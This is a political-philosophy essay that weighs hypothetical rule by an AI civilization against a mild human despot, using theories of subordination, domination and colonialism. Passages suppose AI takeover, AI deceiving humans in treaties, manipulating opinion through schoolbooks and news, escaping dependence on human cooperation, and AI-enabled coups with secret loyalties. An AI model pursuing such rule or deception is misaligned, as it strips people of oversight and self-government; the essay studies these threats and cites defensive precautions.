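People put up with a lot of hierarchy without feeling degraded. A flight attendant can order a passenger back to her seat, but he can't tell her whom to marry, and his authority ends when the plane lands. Kolodny calls such limits tempering factors. Hierarchy is also less degrading when the two people are equals in some other relationship, as an employer and a worker are when they are fellow citizens with one vote each.

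Kolodny also cares about how the powerful person decides. The flight attendant must use his power for reasons that anyone would have, such as passenger safety, and with no more discretion than those reasons require. If he makes a passenger sit down because he dislikes her accent, she has a complaint. Kolodny calls power that meets these conditions "depersonalized". He thinks this is enough for flight attendants and professors. Because a state has far more power and is much harder to escape, he also requires that citizens have equal influence over the people who run it.

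By this standard, the mild despot subordinates his ten million subjects because they have no influence over him, even if he governs selflessly and by strict rules.

### An inference about AI

A resident can rank below the mayor, but Kolodny thinks it would be "a kind of category mistake" to say that she ranks below the town council. In passages that Pettit quotes, Kolodny restricts subordination to genuine relationships between "individual, natural persons", one of whom is higher and the other lower. It makes sense to ask whether the mayor gets more courtesy around town than she does, but it is odd to ask whether she or the council has the higher standing. The same is true of a state, so any complaint she has about rank is against the officials.

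Kolodny accepts that a council or a state can have a will, and that being under its power may be objectionable. He thinks ranking below another person is more clearly objectionable.

Kolodny doesn't discuss AI here, so this is an inference from his premises. If only natural persons can be anyone's superiors, an AI civilization could dominate a whole population without subordinating anybody, whereas a human despot would both dominate and subordinate his subjects. People under either kind of rule would have the republican complaint about domination, but only the despot's subjects would also have Kolodny's complaint about subordination.

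The 2025 replies lend this some support. Kolodny writes there that the objection to being under someone's power weakens as the situation gets closer to not being under another natural person at all. Human officials can only approximate this, by keeping their own wishes out of their decisions. People who lived under an AI civilization would have no natural person over them. It seems to follow that they wouldn't need equal influence over the AIs, because Kolodny requires equal influence to keep citizens from ranking below their rulers. This is awkward for a theory he uses to defend democracy, though he could still object to AI rule on other grounds, such as how badly it treated people.

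### Replacing officials with machines

Sparks and Jayaram (2022), in *Rule by Automation*, make a related case about much simpler machines, such as cameras that issue traffic tickets and algorithms that decide on bail. They argue that governments can make people both freer and more equal by replacing officials' discretion with automated decisions.

Republicans and egalitarians both value the rule of law because it limits officials' power to treat people as they please. But officials need some discretion to apply the law. If the police may search anyone on "reasonable suspicion", an officer has to decide what is suspicious, and the courts will often defer to him. Pettit thinks such discretion is compatible with freedom if people can contest the decision, have good grounds to trust the officer, and share equally in control of the law, which must rest on reasons that everyone can accept. Sparks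 and Jayaram reply that someone searched without her consent is still at the mercy of the officer's will, even if he means well, and that trust in the police is hard to secure.

A machine in the officer's place would have no moods, and nobody would gain anything by flattering it. It might apply a rule badly because of a flaw in its design, but it couldn't do so in bad faith. Sparks and Jayaram say that automated systems can't dominate anyone because they aren't agents.

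They also deny that such systems can be anyone's social superiors, citing a 2019 essay by Kolodny, and compare the machines to dead legislators. Kolodny had written favourably of people inheriting many of their laws, because nobody has an ongoing social relationship with the dead and so nobody ranks below them. Unlike dead legislators, however, a machine can enforce its laws.

One objection is that officials could build their own wishes into the machine. Sparks and Jayaram think this would still be an improvement, because the officials would have to decide in general terms and in advance, instead of deciding separately about each person in front of them. But they agree that it isn't good enough, since a bank's loan algorithm, for instance, may simply serve the bankers. They think automation properly reduces domination only if the people's representatives adopt the system, citizens can contest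 its decisions, and it gives weight only to factors everyone can accept.

Their argument about freedom applies much better to a traffic camera than to an AI civilization. A population of AIs that could pursue their own goals would be agents, and if they ran the courts, they would exercise discretion, so the accused would depend on their will instead of a human judge's. If Kolodny is right that only natural persons can be superiors, the argument about equality would apply to a superintelligence as well as to a camera, because it doesn't require the machine to lack a will.

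### Somebody to blame

Sparks and Jayaram admit that most people would feel uneasy if a machine sent them to prison, even if the sentence was perfectly just. They offer a rival reading of freedom and equality that might explain this unease. On this reading, people in a free and equal society need some good relationships with those in power, as well as an absence of bad ones.

One suggestion is that a judge, unlike a machine, could one day stand trial himself, but few judges ever do. The legal scholars Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson think it is enough that the judge and the accused could have been in each other's place. Sparks and Jayaram doubt this. They imagine a society that picks its rulers at random in childhood and keeps them in power for life. Anyone there could have been a ruler, but the rulers' decisions wouldn't be democratic.

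They prefer the idea that the accused can judge the judge. She can blame and resent him, and because he is human, he may mind. In a caste system, by contrast, people at the bottom aren't supposed to blame those at the top. Arguing with a clerk who is only following the rules is frustrating because you have a complaint and nobody to blame. The clerk's superiors are responsible for the rules, but they are somewhere else and can say they never foresaw such a case.

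This seems to count in the despot's favour because his subjects can at least hate him, although despots tend to imprison people who express that hatred. But Sparks and Jayaram note that their claim about blame would be false of a highly advanced AI with something equivalent to a will, a possibility they set aside as remote. An AI that can dominate people needs something like a will, so it may also be a fit target for blame. It is harder to say whether the AI would mind being blamed. An angry crowd might trouble the despot but not the AI, or the AI might take the crowd's anger more seriously than he did.

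### The people behind the machine

Müller (2023), in the conference paper *Political Equality and Algorithmic Rule*, argues that rule by algorithms would not remove Kolodny's complaint, although it might seem to free people from the authority of other people. An algorithm that decides on parole or welfare makes decisions more predictable, which limits how some people can use their power over others, but the people who deploy the algorithm still have that power.

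Branford (2026), in *Dehumanising Borders*, reaches a similar conclusion about immigration. A migrant at a border is in a relationship, through a chain of officials, with the citizens for whom the border exists. Branford argues that if those citizens let an AI decide who enters, they only hide behind the machine without repairing that relationship. Similarly, if a feudal lord let dice decide what happened to his serfs, the serfs would still be beneath him, because he would have chosen the dice and could stop using them.

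Branford thinks the machine may even make things worse. Someone who has overcome obstacles to reach a border and then finds an AI deciding her future may conclude that her case doesn't deserve a person's attention. Customers feel a mild version of this when a company sends them to a chatbot. This counts against the idea that a machine is always the less degrading judge. But the insult comes from the people who put the machine there, so it isn't an example of an AI degrading anyone by itself.

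These objections are convincing when owners rule through AI. They don't apply if no owner is left, and may not apply if the owners have lost effective control. Lazar (2024) suggests in *Automatic Authorities* that a system itself may be exercising power if it has learned its own behaviour and works too fast and on too large a scale for its owners to control.

One example is the AI agent that kept running two hundred flats after its company went bankrupt. If Kolodny is right, the tenants ranked below the company's directors before the bankruptcy and below nobody afterwards, though the same agent still controlled the locks on their doors. The change was real, since they no longer had to be polite to a director they met in the lift or watch him grow rich on their rent. But they would still have had to be careful about what they told the newspapers, and they probably would not have felt much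 less humiliated.

Rule by an AI civilization could also leave people subordinate to one another. If the AIs listened to some families more than others, those families would have more influence than their neighbours, and the neighbours might start bringing them gifts. Despots have courtiers for the same reason, but a despot can hardly rule without them, while an AI civilization could rely on its own machines and treat all humans alike if it chose to.

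### Whether an AI could be a superior

The inference depends on the word "natural" in Kolodny's phrase "individual, natural persons", and his argument about councils doesn't obviously justify that word. Comparing a resident's rank with a council's is odd because a council isn't an individual, but a single AI might be one. It might have a name and an office, and people might stand up when it spoke to them. It would then make sense to ask whether people showed it more courtesy than they showed the mayor.

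We can test this by adapting Kolodny's example of unequal punishments. Suppose courts punished people more harshly for damaging an AI than for injuring a human, though both penalties deterred equally well. Humans would look very much like a lower caste. Anyone who denied this only because the AIs weren't born would need to explain why birth matters so much.

One possible explanation is that people can complain about rank only when they have a claim to equality. In a 2016 paper that Müller quotes, Kolodny describes subordination as inferiority to individuals "with whom one has a claim to stand as an equal". A human despot is such an individual. He was born as helpless as his subjects and will die as they do, and bowing to him is galling partly because he is no better than they are. A superintelligence would be more capable than its subjects. But greater capability doesn't by itself confer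 higher moral status, and few people think that a human genius is entitled to have others bow to him.

Branford gives a different reason to deny that people can have this kind of relationship with an AI. To relate as equals, both parties must recognise each other's moral claims, and Branford thinks that present AI systems can't, because they lack a coherent self and don't understand what is morally at stake. This reason depends on what AI systems can do rather than how they came into existence, so it might stop applying. Branford allows that an AI with machine equivalents of human moral capacities could take part in the moral community, but thinks this is well beyond anyone's present grasp.

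If such an AI existed, it could presumably be a superior as well as an equal. An AI's rule would therefore be more degrading the more the AI resembled a person, so one that cared about its subjects' dignity would have a reason to be as impersonal as possible. Yet people who had to live under an AI might well prefer one that understood them.

### Fear and flattery

Sparrow expects people to pander to a friendly AI to keep it friendly. Kolodny counts pandering as submission, along with fear, and also gratitude for the powerful person's restraint. So people living under an AI might do everything that subordinated people do, even if they weren't subordinated by Kolodny's definition.

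Someone who accepts the inference can reply that fear alone doesn't make anyone inferior. A hiker who lowers his eyes and backs away from a bear hasn't entered a hierarchy beneath it. This reply seems right about bears but is less convincing about a ruler that talks. A woman who thanks the AI every morning for leaving her family alone, teaches her children to do the same, and never contradicts it at meetings lives much as a despot's courtier does. Learning that the AI didn't count as a natural person would give her little reason to feel that she had kept her dignity.

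Kolodny traces people's dislike of subordination to "the natural-historical legacy of pecking order in other social animals". If so, people may well feel this dislike towards anything that behaves like a superior, whether or not it is one.

### Torvald and Nora

Pettit rejects Kolodny's charge that republicans worry about mere possibilities, and he also disputes Kolodny's account of what people under a master complain about. Kolodny claims that words such as "mastery" and "servitude" refer to subordination to another person. Pettit answers that a master is someone with a certain power, and that a servant's main complaint is about what the master can do to him. Low rank usually follows once everyone knows about the power.

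Kolodny and the republicans both begin from slavery and caste, and Pettit concedes that either view can explain why these are wrong. He quotes the philosopher Jake Zuehl, who says "their wrongness is heavily overdetermined". A slave is in his owner's power and also ranks below him, so slavery can't show which of the two matters more, and a better test would be a case where only one is present.

Pettit uses Henrik Ibsen's play *A Doll's House* (1879) as an example. Torvald indulges his wife, Nora, but law and custom give him power over her. Pettit argues that if Torvald bore her nothing but goodwill, and perhaps even regretted his legal power, that would end her subordination. But he would still dominate her, because he could do as he liked with her if he changed his mind.

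Pettit argues that if attitudes can end subordination, Nora might also end it herself by treating Torvald's power with indifference or defiance. Wives who didn't manage this would then be partly to blame for their own position. A change in the law wouldn't be necessary to end subordination, and it might not be sufficient either, since husbands and wives could go on thinking of wives as inferior. By contrast, he thinks a change in the law is both necessary and sufficient to end domination.

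Pettit relies a little too quickly on Torvald's goodwill. On Kolodny's account, submission alone is enough for subordination, so Nora would still rank below even the kindest husband as long as she felt grateful to him for not using his power. Ibsen's Torvald is also a poor example of a man who regrets his position, since he forbids his wife macaroons and calls her his little squirrel. But Pettit's argument requires only that a couple could both have the right attitudes, and such couples surely existed under the old marriage laws.

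Pettit suspects that Kolodny's theory is similarly lenient towards governments. If officials could avoid subordinating anyone by voluntarily following the right principles, citizens wouldn't need a way to force them to. Kolodny left open in his 2023 book whether equal influence was required. In his 2025 replies, he requires it for at least the higher levels of the state, so a virtuous despot would still subordinate his subjects while he governed them.

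If a retired despot disliked his old power and never used it, and his former subjects neither feared nor thanked him, he would no longer rank above them in Kolodny's sense. He would still be their master, though, as long as the army would obey him. According to the inference, people under an AI civilization would be in the same position, with a master but no superior.

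## Is rule by outsiders worse than rule by a tyrant from one's own people?

If nobody can rank below a machine, AI rule lacks one of the wrongs of human tyranny. But it may share another wrong with colonial rule. Many people think Britain wronged Indians by governing them at all, however honest its officials were. An AI civilization would also be a population of powerful newcomers that took charge of the existing inhabitants. A home-grown despot may be just as hard to remove, but he is one of the people he rules.

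### Colonial rule at its best

In the Congo Free State, which King Leopold of Belgium owned personally, officials held men's families hostage until the men brought in their quota of wild rubber. Up to half of the inhabitants died before Leopold's rule ended (Stilz 2015, *Decolonization and Self-Determination*). But human tyrants have also committed atrocities against their own people, so atrocities don't show that rule by outsiders is worse in itself. The comparison with colonial rule can count against a mild AI civilization only if colonial rule is wrong even when the colonizers govern well.

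Ypi argues in *What's Wrong with Colonialism* (2013) that rule by outsiders is worse, because it puts people in a political association without giving them an equal say in its terms. She compares this to forced marriage. Suppose your parents marry you to a man who drinks and tyrannizes the household, then end that marriage and force you to marry someone richer and better-looking. Even if the second husband is an improvement, your parents have wronged you again, because you still had no say. A benign empire that replaces a local tyrant wrongs people in the same way.

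For Ypi, fair terms require the honest agreement of the people who will live under them, and colonisers seldom sought it. In the English text of the Treaty of Waitangi, Maori chiefs gave Queen Victoria all their powers of sovereignty, but in the Maori text they gave up only "the government over their land" and kept the full exercise of their chieftainship. An AI drafting a treaty with humans could presumably mislead them more skilfully than the Queen's negotiator misled the chiefs.

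Ypi avoids basing her case on land rights because colonisers found arguments about land useful. The eighteenth-century jurist Emer de Vattel thought that peoples who lived by hunting and herding took up more land than they needed, and so couldn't complain if "more industrious" nations occupied part of it. An AI civilization could make the same argument to farmers whose fields would be more productive under solar panels.

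Stilz considers what people would still lack if outsiders did give them an equal say. Suppose that in 2011 France had overthrown Gaddafi, annexed Libya, governed it justly and given every Libyan the same vote as a French citizen. France might even have held a referendum on the annexation across both countries and won it with French votes. Libya would still have had no say of its own. An AI civilization could similarly offer humans equal votes. If ten million humans shared a parliament with 990 million AIs, the humans would hold one vote in a hundred, and the AIs could reduce that share by copying themselves before the next election.

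Stilz thinks the Libyans would have lost something because people are "makers" of their institutions as well as "takers" of their benefits. Citizens keep a state going by obeying its laws, paying its taxes and cooperating with its officials. If they do this willingly, they can see the state as something they have made together. Albert Einstein reportedly felt no such attachment and compared his relationship with the state to one with a life insurance company. A just annexation would change nothing for someone like him, but Stilz expects most people would protest.

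For Stilz, a state's claim to rule depends on whether it protects basic rights and whether most citizens freely affirm it. Foreign rule can eventually pass this test. American planters overthrew the queen of Hawaii in 1893, but 93 per cent of the islanders who voted on statehood in the 1950s were in favour. But the Irish, who elected members of the British Parliament from 1801, still wanted to leave.

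In *On the Distinctive Procedural Wrong of Colonialism* (2015), Valentini doubts that colonialism involves any special wrong of this kind. Valentini imagines that Sweden peacefully takes over Canada and governs it justly. If this is wrong because individual Canadians didn't agree to it, then nearly every government wrongs its citizens in the same way, since hardly any Spanish or Dutch citizens ever agreed to theirs. If it is wrong because Canada as a collective didn't agree, then it would also be wrong to take over a tyranny whose subjects would welcome the change, because the tyrannical state wouldn't agree either. Valentini rejects that result, arguing that collectives matter only for what they do for individuals.

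Valentini leaves open whether Sweden's takeover of Canada is wrong. It may only seem wrong because real takeovers are usually violent. Or it may be wrong because Canada was already reasonably just, so its citizens had a legitimate interest in keeping institutions they had made, or in having others respect their decision-making procedures. Either way, a takeover that frees people from a tyrant doesn't involve this wrong.

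### An argument from self-government

These ideas suggest an argument that AI rule is worse than rule by an equally mild human tyrant:

1. A people has a claim to govern itself, and outsiders who rule it violate that claim.
2. Humanity is a people.
3. AIs are outsiders to humanity, while a human tyrant is not.
4. A tyrant from within a people violates its claim to govern itself less than an outsider with the same power does.
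5. So an AI civilization would violate humanity's claim to govern itself more than a human tyrant would.

The sociologist Michael Hechter gives a reason to doubt the first premise. In *Alien Rule* (2013), he argues that foreign rule can become legitimate if it is effective and fair, meaning that the rulers provide a growing economy and public goods that suit the local culture, and follow just procedures. His examples include the Republic of Genoa, Taiwan under Japanese rule, university departments in receivership, and stepfamilies. He also speculates about an international market in government, where an AI would be a strong competitor.

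Hechter doesn't think most empires met this standard. In the book's *Conclusion* (2014), he writes that foreign rulers have often had a lamentable record, because they usually came for markets, labour and raw materials, and that people eventually resist rulers who exploit them. An AI civilization with no use for human labour would have one less reason to exploit people, but it might still want their land.

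But people can accept a ruler who wrongs them, as the lucky slave accepts his master. Hechter's cases show that foreigners can win people over, but not that they have a right to rule.

Foreign rulers also seem to start at a disadvantage. *The Legitimacy of Alien Rulers* (Horne, Ben-Nun Bloom and colleagues, 2016) reports a laboratory experiment in which American and Israeli students complied less with outsiders than with rulers from their own group. Giving the outsiders the power to punish didn't raise compliance to the same level. Stilz would expect rulers in that position to use more force. An AI civilization might not need to, because it could do most of the work of government without human cooperation. It might also win people's approval by writing their schoolbooks and choosing their news. Stilz wouldn't count that approval, because she requires that people be free to form and express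 their own opinions.

Pettit's 2026 paper further limits the first premise. Pettit is happy to assume that if dominating a collective matters, it matters because of the effect on the individuals in it. Anyone who accepts this assumption can't just say that AI rule wrongs "humanity". They have to name something that individuals lose when the ruler is an outsider, and the best candidate is Stilz's interest in being a maker.

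### Whether humanity is a people

The second premise is harder to defend than it looks. Stilz argues that a group becomes a people only by running political institutions together and coming to affirm them, which is why Belgium, India and Canada can each be one people despite their mixture of cultures. Humanity as a whole has no government of that kind. Few people pay taxes to the United Nations or think of its resolutions as their own work.

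On this view, an AI civilization that took over the world would violate the claims of many separate peoples, and humanity would have no further claim of its own. This doesn't excuse the AIs, since violating two hundred claims is worse than violating one. But it complicates the comparison with a human tyrant. If a general from Lisbon conquered the world, he would be a foreigner to everyone except the Portuguese, who make up less than 1 per cent of humanity. He would count as an insider only if all humans already formed one people.

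AI rule might create such a people. Stilz allows that an organised liberation movement can supply the political relationship a people needs, even if that people has never had a state. A worldwide human movement with broadly representative institutions could supply it for humanity. Humanity would then have a claim to govern itself, though it would have acquired that claim by resisting the AIs.

The argument can also apply to a single country instead of all humanity, for example to the ten million people under the mild despot. They could well be a people already. But then an AI is an outsider to them in much the way that a Swede is to Canadians, and the argument doesn't depend on the AI's being a machine.

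AIs may not be outsiders. Imperial governors came from another country and could return to it. Human companies build AI systems and train them largely on human writing, so an AI civilization would have no mother country to withdraw to. Ypi also takes colonialism to be the subjugation of one people by another. A single superintelligence isn't a people, so its rule would be more like a foreign king's than an empire's.

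### What a home-grown tyrant takes away

An obvious objection to the fourth premise is that a home-grown tyrant also ends self-government. Collective self-determination means that a people governs itself, and the despot's ten million subjects do not govern themselves. It is hard to see why their claim to self-determination should be any less violated because the despot is one of their own people.

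None of the accounts of colonialism gives the premise much support. Ypi puts colonialism in the same family of wrongs as apartheid and the oppression of minorities, and explicitly declines to say whether it is worse than oppression at home. For Valentini, if a just takeover isn't wrong in itself, what matters is whether individuals have equal standing under the law, whoever makes it. The suggestion that people's procedures should be respected doesn't favour the tyrant either. A general who overthrows his country's constitution breaks the rules its citizens use to make decisions, just as an invading army does. He may wrong them more, since he was supposed to be on their side.

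Few former colonies have asked their old rulers to come back, even when the governments that followed were dictatorships, which seems to support the view that rule by outsiders is worse. But Stilz offers another explanation, comparing former colonies to the wife of a reformed alcoholic, who may reasonably want to leave him even though he is now sober and loving. People who refuse to have an empire back may be responding to what it did to them rather than to its being foreign. An AI civilization might come to power with no such history, although it would soon have one if it took power by force.

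Agrawal and Buchanan (2025), in *The Fundamental Wrong of Colonialism*, locate the basic wrong in the colonisers' attitude that the people they ruled were incapable of managing their own affairs. An AI that took over for humanity's own good might well have this attitude, whereas a man who seizes power to enrich himself need not have any opinion of his subjects' abilities. But many despots have said that their people weren't ready for democracy, and an AI might rule for reasons unrelated to human competence.

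The AI would have better evidence than the colonisers had, since it really might govern better than people could. But people would still be capable of governing themselves. If Finland turned out to be much better governed than Denmark, nobody would conclude that the Danes needed a guardian.

*What Is (Fundamentally or Per Se) Wrong with Colonialism* (2026), a reply to Agrawal and Buchanan, points out that writers such as Ypi and Stilz were asking a different question, about what makes colonialism wrong *per se*. That is the question that matters here, because a mild AI civilization might govern people without despising them.

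Stilz's idea that people are makers is the best support for the premise. Millions of the despot's subjects collect taxes, teach children and settle disputes for him, and if he lets them speak freely, they may come to see the state as partly their own work. Stilz doesn't think this requires full democracy. An AI civilization could do all of these jobs better and without human help. People would then have excellent schools and courts that they had no part in running.

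That would be a real loss, and human despots have rarely been able to inflict it. But the loss comes from shutting people out of the work. An AI civilization could let people keep running the schools and courts, and a human despot with enough machines could dismiss every clerk and teacher in the country. The difference matters in practice, but it doesn't show that rule by outsiders is worse in itself.

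### Changing only the ruler

Changing only the ruler makes it easier to see what people might object to in an AI. Suppose a general born in the capital rules the ten million. She governs mildly under a published code of law, and nobody can remove her. Any ruler who replaces her in the example has the same power and uses it in the same way.

Suppose first that the general dies and is replaced by an upload, a computer program that reproduces the workings of her brain closely enough to think and remember as she did. It has no body, and biologists might not classify it as human. But it remembers the same streets and the same war, and it has the same feelings about the country. Many of her subjects would probably feel that the same woman was in charge, or at least someone from the same country. If they are right, lacking a biological body does little to make a ruler an outsider.

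They might feel differently after the upload had spent three hundred years thinking at high speed and talking mostly to other programs. It would still have the same origins but would no longer share much of its life with anyone in the country, so a ruler who starts as an insider can become an outsider.

People ruled by an extraterrestrial that had landed a year earlier could make almost every complaint against it that they could make against an AI. It would be a stranger who knew them mainly from reports, and any friends and family it had would live elsewhere. They could make many of the same complaints about a human governor sent by a distant empire who barely spoke their language. So these objections have little to do with whether the ruler is artificial, or even whether it is human.

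Suppose a family in the capital raises an AI alongside their own children. It attends the local school, has friends it would miss, and argues about football. In the chapter *Alien Rule and Its Discontents* (2013), Hechter defines alien rule as government by people from a different cultural group. By that definition, the AI might be less alien than a human governor from a foreign country.

A ruler can know a culture without belonging to it, however. Some colonial officials compiled excellent dictionaries of their subjects' languages but remained outsiders. An AI that has read every book in the national library may be in the same position. To be a member, it would also have to live under the country's laws like everyone else and have something to lose if the country did badly. A human despot usually has some stake in the country because he lives there, although he may keep his money abroad.

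A stake like that matters mostly because it gives people a reason to expect decent treatment. If the despot drinks from the river too, he is less likely to let a factory poison it. But the comparison assumes that both rulers act the same way, so the AI protects the river just as well. That leaves only the wish for a ruler who shares his subjects' risks, which is understandable but matters much less than the need for clean water.

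People might also care whether someone like them could hold the office. A sergeant's daughter might have become the general, but no human could become the AI. Colonial governments often kept senior posts for their own people, and their subjects rightly resented it. But a hereditary monarchy also closes its highest office to nearly everyone, and an AI civilization could open seats on its council to humans. If it awarded those seats by ability, humans might never win one. Valentini makes a similar point about democracies, where people without charisma or a good education have little chance of becoming president. The gap between humans and a superintelligence would be far larger.

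A chance of holding the office isn't worth much to the people who never hold it, just as a slave isn't any freer because he might one day own slaves.

### Taking humanity's side

Someone might still prefer the general to the AI from the local school simply because the general is human. Luck is suspicious of this kind of preference, and imagines an alien civilization that could interfere in human affairs whenever it wanted, but is good and intelligent enough to do so only when that is right. Luck writes that wishing no such civilization existed would be "a particularly egregious instance of anthropocentricity".

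Republicans can answer this easily, because they object to the aliens' uncontrolled power and would object just as much if humans held it. Someone can also be glad that a civilization exists without wanting it to be in charge, as a Canadian can be glad that Sweden exists. The aliens might even agree that they shouldn't be in charge. *Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011), a Speaking of Research blog post about imaginary alien visitors, suggests that a moral and advanced species would adopt something like the "prime directive" of science fiction, a rule against interfering with less developed civilizations.

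The argument from self-government treats a human tyrant as the lesser evil because he is human, so it is more exposed to Luck's charge. Its defenders could reply that people are entitled to favour their own kind. The philosopher Bernard Williams defended such partiality in his essay *The Human Prejudice*. According to the teaching notes *Bernard Williams, The "Human Prejudice" ("privilege")*, he thought that being human is itself a reason for special concern. If you hear that a human being is trapped in a burning building, you don't need to know how intelligent they are before you try to get them out.

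Critics call this speciesism and compare it to racism. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, defends Williams against two of these critics, Peter Singer and Julian Savulescu. Savulescu complains, among other things, that Williams underestimates how much speciesism resembles racism and sexism, and ignores how arbitrary it is to care about species membership.

Even if Williams and Grau are right, their view gives us little reason to prefer the human tyrant. People who care about the person in the burning building want that person rescued, whether or not the rescuer is human. Similarly, special concern for human beings is a reason to want a ruler who treats them well, but not a reason to want a human ruler as such. If the AI would treat them better than the tyrant would, this concern favours the AI, and if the two would treat them equally well, it favours neither.

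The Gorgon post also considers what people should do if the visitors attack. It borrows Williams's answer that only one question remains: "Which side are you on?" In a war of extermination, the answer is clear. But a home-grown despot and his subjects are all human, and he can override their interests whenever he likes, so loyalty to humanity is at least as good a reason to oppose him as to obey him. Hechter begins his chapter on alien rule with George Orwell's complaint that people will excuse almost any outrage, including torture and the bombing of civilians, if their own side commits it.

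A humanist could make a more modest claim, that humans have reason to want humans to decide what happens to them, just as a family may want to settle its own quarrels even if a neighbour would do it better. This idea is attractive and needn't involve contempt for anyone else. But it is a reason to want people to share in decisions, and under a despot only one person decides. If we say that we still govern ourselves when one of us governs all the rest, we are counting his power as ours. The ten million would be just as wrong to say they governed themselves under an AI that had grown up among them. Whether keeping control in human hands should outrank everything else is a separate matter.

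## Is an AI ruler harder to check than a human despot?

A human despot's subjects don't govern themselves just because he is one of them, but they may find him easier to bring down than an AI ruler. He needs other people's help to rule and will eventually die, while an AI civilization might have neither weakness.

### What a despot needs from other people

The mild despot can't police a country of ten million by himself. He needs soldiers who will fire on his orders, collectors who will hand over the taxes, and clerks who will carry out his decrees in villages he has never seen. He also needs farmers to keep farming so that all these people can eat.

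A despot's need for soldiers and taxpayers restrains him even though no constitution does. If his soldiers come from the north, he will hesitate to send them against a northern town, and if he taxes the farmers too heavily, they will hide their grain. Since the capacity to interfere comes in degrees, a despot whose army might refuse an order dominates his subjects somewhat less than one whose army would obey anything.

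Most of this leverage belongs to the people nearest to the despot, though. The Praetorian Guard murdered several Roman emperors, and in the year 193 it sold the throne to the highest bidder. The emperors had good reason to fear the guard, but that gave a farmer in Gaul no say in how they ruled him. A despot's dependence on his soldiers helps other people only if the soldiers care about those people.

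Old age also limits a human despot, because he can't supervise the heir he chooses once he is dead. In 1969 Francisco Franco named Prince Juan Carlos as his successor, expecting him to continue the dictatorship. Franco died in 1975, and within two years Spain had an elected parliament.

An AI ruler would need electricity, chips and data centres, and at first it would probably need people to keep them running. A strike at the power stations might threaten it more than a riot, although the strikers would suffer too if its machines delivered their food. Once it had enough robots to do the maintenance, it could manage without people. It wouldn't grow old, and if it wanted a successor, it could test one for years before handing over power.

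An AI civilization that didn't need people could also be more dangerous to them. Bales points out in a note that if humans are of no value to AI systems, the systems have one less reason not to harm them.

### If everybody stopped obeying

The sixteenth-century French writer Étienne de La Boétie found hope in a tyrant's dependence on his subjects. As Pettit summarises the argument, the people sustain a despotism by paying its taxes, obeying its laws and recognising its authority, so they must also be able to stop sustaining it. If this is right, a despot's subjects already have a check on him but have failed to use it.

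Pettit thinks the conclusion doesn't follow. Each subject pays his taxes because he expects the others to pay theirs, and together they keep the regime going. But they have no plan for stopping together, so nobody knows when to stop or whether the neighbours would join in, and anyone who stops paying alone will lose their house.

This seems right about most despotisms most of the time, but a plan can emerge. Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, say that people who share a wish can act on it together only if they are all aware that they share it and have an obvious strategy, such as a time and place to meet. In Leipzig in 1989, the Monday prayers at St Nicholas Church provided both. People who wanted change in East Germany knew where to find others who did, and each week they could see how many had come. On October 9 about 70,000 people marched, and the police let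 them pass. The Berlin Wall opened a month later.

So La Boétie was right that a despot's subjects could become able to bring him down, but wrong if he thought they can do it whenever they like. That possibility gives them a better chance of becoming free, but by republican standards it doesn't make them any freer today, just as a worker isn't free of her employer merely because she might one day organise a union.

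People under an AI civilization that didn't need them would have no such chance. Even if they overcame all the difficulties the Leipzig marchers faced, and millions of them agreed to stay home on the same Monday, the power stations would still run and the decrees would still go out. Refusing to cooperate puts pressure only on a ruler who needs the cooperation. They would need something more, such as a weapon, a working off switch or a powerful ally.

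### A despot with AI enforcers

A human despot could also escape most of these needs. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, assess the risk that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize a state. They think heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies are the most likely to do this, and warn that it could happen in established democracies.

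The central observation in *AI-enabled coups* is that even dictators have always needed other people, because armies need personnel and governments need civil servants. AI systems that could do this work would remove that need. The officers in Leipzig could look at the crowd and decide not to shoot, but a despot whose drones obeyed only him would not depend on his officers' decisions.

Davidson and colleagues concentrate on AI that surpasses the best human experts at tasks such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking, because anyone who wants to overthrow a government needs an advantage over the people defending it. A ruler already in power may need much less capable AI. Machines that guard a square or read people's mail need only be reliable and numerous. Rulers with large oil revenues already rely less on taxpayers than other rulers do, and cheap machine labour could let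 them rely less on soldiers and clerks too.

This despot would still grow old, and he would now depend on the AI. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* points out that someone who seizes power this way has to trust the AI, and can't easily use humans to control it at the same time. His subjects would have very little leverage whether or not the AI could refuse his orders. If it could, he would depend on it as Roman emperors depended on their guard, and the AI would be his subjects' master whether or not he kept his position. If it couldn't, they would be living under one of the least restrained human rulers in history.

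Some of the precautions that Davidson and colleagues recommend would keep an aspiring despot dependent on more people. Governments should buy the AI for their critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that no single company or official controls all of it. Companies should share their most advanced systems with several parties and inspect them for secret loyalties (hidden dispositions to serve one person). These measures have to come before the coup, because a despot who has already replaced his army has no reason to allow inspections.

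### Three powers that make a state a master

A ruler's need for help is an unreliable check, and republicans have always wanted something more dependable. In his 2026 paper, Pettit describes three powers that would let a state dominate its citizens, and a remedy for each.

A state has *corralling* power if it can force people to live under it or stop them from leaving, as East Germany did with the Berlin Wall. The remedy is a constitutional ban on fencing people in, which the citizens themselves uphold. Pettit doesn't blame any existing state for the fact that everyone has to live under some state, since he regards this as a historical necessity. He also doesn't blame a state if other countries refuse to admit its emigrants.

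An AI or a despot that ruled one country could let people leave, but they would be relying on the ruler's word. An AI that took over the whole world couldn't use Pettit's excuse, because it would have abolished the alternatives itself.

*Discriminatory* power is the power to pick on particular people rather than treat like cases alike. The remedy is the rule of law, which requires laws to be general, public, stable and understandable, and officials to apply them uniformly. Pettit doubts that a state would follow such rules unless the constitution divided it into parts that check one another, including, at the least, independent judges.

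Even a ruler that applied its laws consistently could evade this remedy, because a law can be general in form and still have a target. After Reconstruction, several southern American states required voters to pass a literacy test and exempted men whose ancestors had been entitled to vote before black men were. These laws didn't mention race, but everyone knew what they were for, and the Supreme Court struck one down in 1915. An AI that wanted to punish the newspaper editor and forty of her friends might write a planning regulation that sounded neutral but applied only to those forty-one households. A human judge might never discover why it had chosen that regulation out of the thousands it could have written.

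A state that could neither confine people nor single them out might still have *discretionary* power, the power to impose whatever laws it likes as long as they apply to everyone, such as a law closing every theatre in the country. Pettit's democratic remedies are elections, public supervision of other appointments, and contestation. The mild despot has this power in full, and so would a mild AI civilization, even if it treated everyone equally.

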